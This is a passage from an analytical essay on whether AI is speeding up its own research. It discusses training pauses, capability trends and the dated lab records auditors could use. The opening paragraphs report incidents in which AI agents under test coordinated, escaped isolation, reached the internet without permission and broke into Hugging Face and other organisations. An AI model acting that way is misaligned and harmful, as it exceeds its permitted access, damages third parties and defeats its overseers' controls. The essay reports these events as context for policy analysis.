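In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of roughly 1,200 of its AI agents. As Chan and colleagues recount, the agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they coordinated, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then stopped part of the reinforcement learning of its latest models for two weeks. Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run stayed on hold until August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic, whose models had breached other organisations in tests, reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

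Two weeks is about as long as the K2 Team's entire post-training, so a pause of that length could double the time needed to post-train a model with an improved method, but it would hardly affect the time needed to train a new base model. Both companies paused reinforcement learning, which is part of post-training, the faster way to get a better model.

OpenAI's second pause, in September, was broader. It covered training, testing and all tool use by the most capable models, according to *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, September 2026). Stopping training delays the next AI researcher, which lengthens τ in the growth equation. Stopping tool use cuts research labour, because it immediately takes the current AI researchers off most of their work.

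A forecaster can't predict such pauses from chip counts or training recipes. They seem likely to become more common if more capable agents cause worse incidents, but competition makes them less likely. On Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's stock-market filing, the company's core plan is to use its AI to improve its AI, it expects to lose to its rivals otherwise, and it won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does too.

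### What current measures of acceleration show

The best-known measures don't show which assumption fits. The frontier on the Capabilities Index has risen in a straight line since September 2024, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* still put the rate at 14 points a year in November 2026. This steady rise seems to be evidence against fast feedback of any kind. But as long as efficiency only triples each year, a three-month wait barely changes how fast a small lead grows, so two years of data can't show which assumption is right, even without noise.

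The index also combines gains from better software with gains from more chips. At 4.5 points per doubling of effective compute, 14 points a year correspond to an 8.6-fold annual increase. Epoch AI estimates that training computation for frontier language models has been growing fivefold a year, which by itself could account for about three quarters of the doublings (own arithmetic). Forethought suggests that software might progress only half as fast if training computation stopped growing. That would halve r, lowering Chan and colleagues' value from 1.39 to about 0.7, which is too low for any acceleration.

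Another popular measure is the length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they would take a human expert. Chan and colleagues note that this length used to double about every seven months and has doubled about every three months since 2024. The pace changed once, around the time reasoning models arrived. A single good discovery can cause such a change under any of the three assumptions, with or without help from AI.

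Measures of AI's share of research are more relevant. Anthropic's figure for lightly supervised work rose from 1% to 26% within months, but the two published endpoints don't show whether it rose smoothly or jumped on the days when researchers received a new model. Anthropic could check which happened. A smooth rise would suggest better tools and prompts, although it could equally reflect people learning to delegate.

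Cunningham and colleagues measure the strength of the loop. Their estimate can't be used to infer τ, since a fixed delay doesn't change whether the loop can sustain itself. They also warn that AI could get better at optimising AI research without getting much better at other work. Such an acceleration might barely show up in a broad index, at least at first.

### Which laboratory records would help

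Cunningham and colleagues name three things they would most like AI companies to publish: how fast algorithmic efficiency grows inside the company, how research spending is split among people, data, experiments and running AI researchers, and how much of the technical progress comes from AI. All three help to estimate r, but none would reveal the delay.

Chan and colleagues want policymakers to consider requiring reports to governments and outside auditors, and their list of what to report includes how far training runs and experiments hold back progress. A company could answer that with a vague paragraph, so dates would be more useful (our proposal). For each model, the report could name the model it was built from and give the start and end dates of each training stage and the first day it did research inside the company. For each major improvement, the report could give the day researchers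 confirmed it, the day it first benefited an existing model, and the day it was first used in a new base model.

With dates for a few dozen such improvements, an auditor could see what fraction reached an existing model and how long the rest were delayed. Estimating φ would also require data on the AI researchers' productivity, because a method that reaches an existing model may barely improve its research. These records would be valuable to competitors, which is a reason to give them to auditors rather than publish them. Collecting the dates shouldn't be difficult, since a developer needs most of them to manage its training runs.
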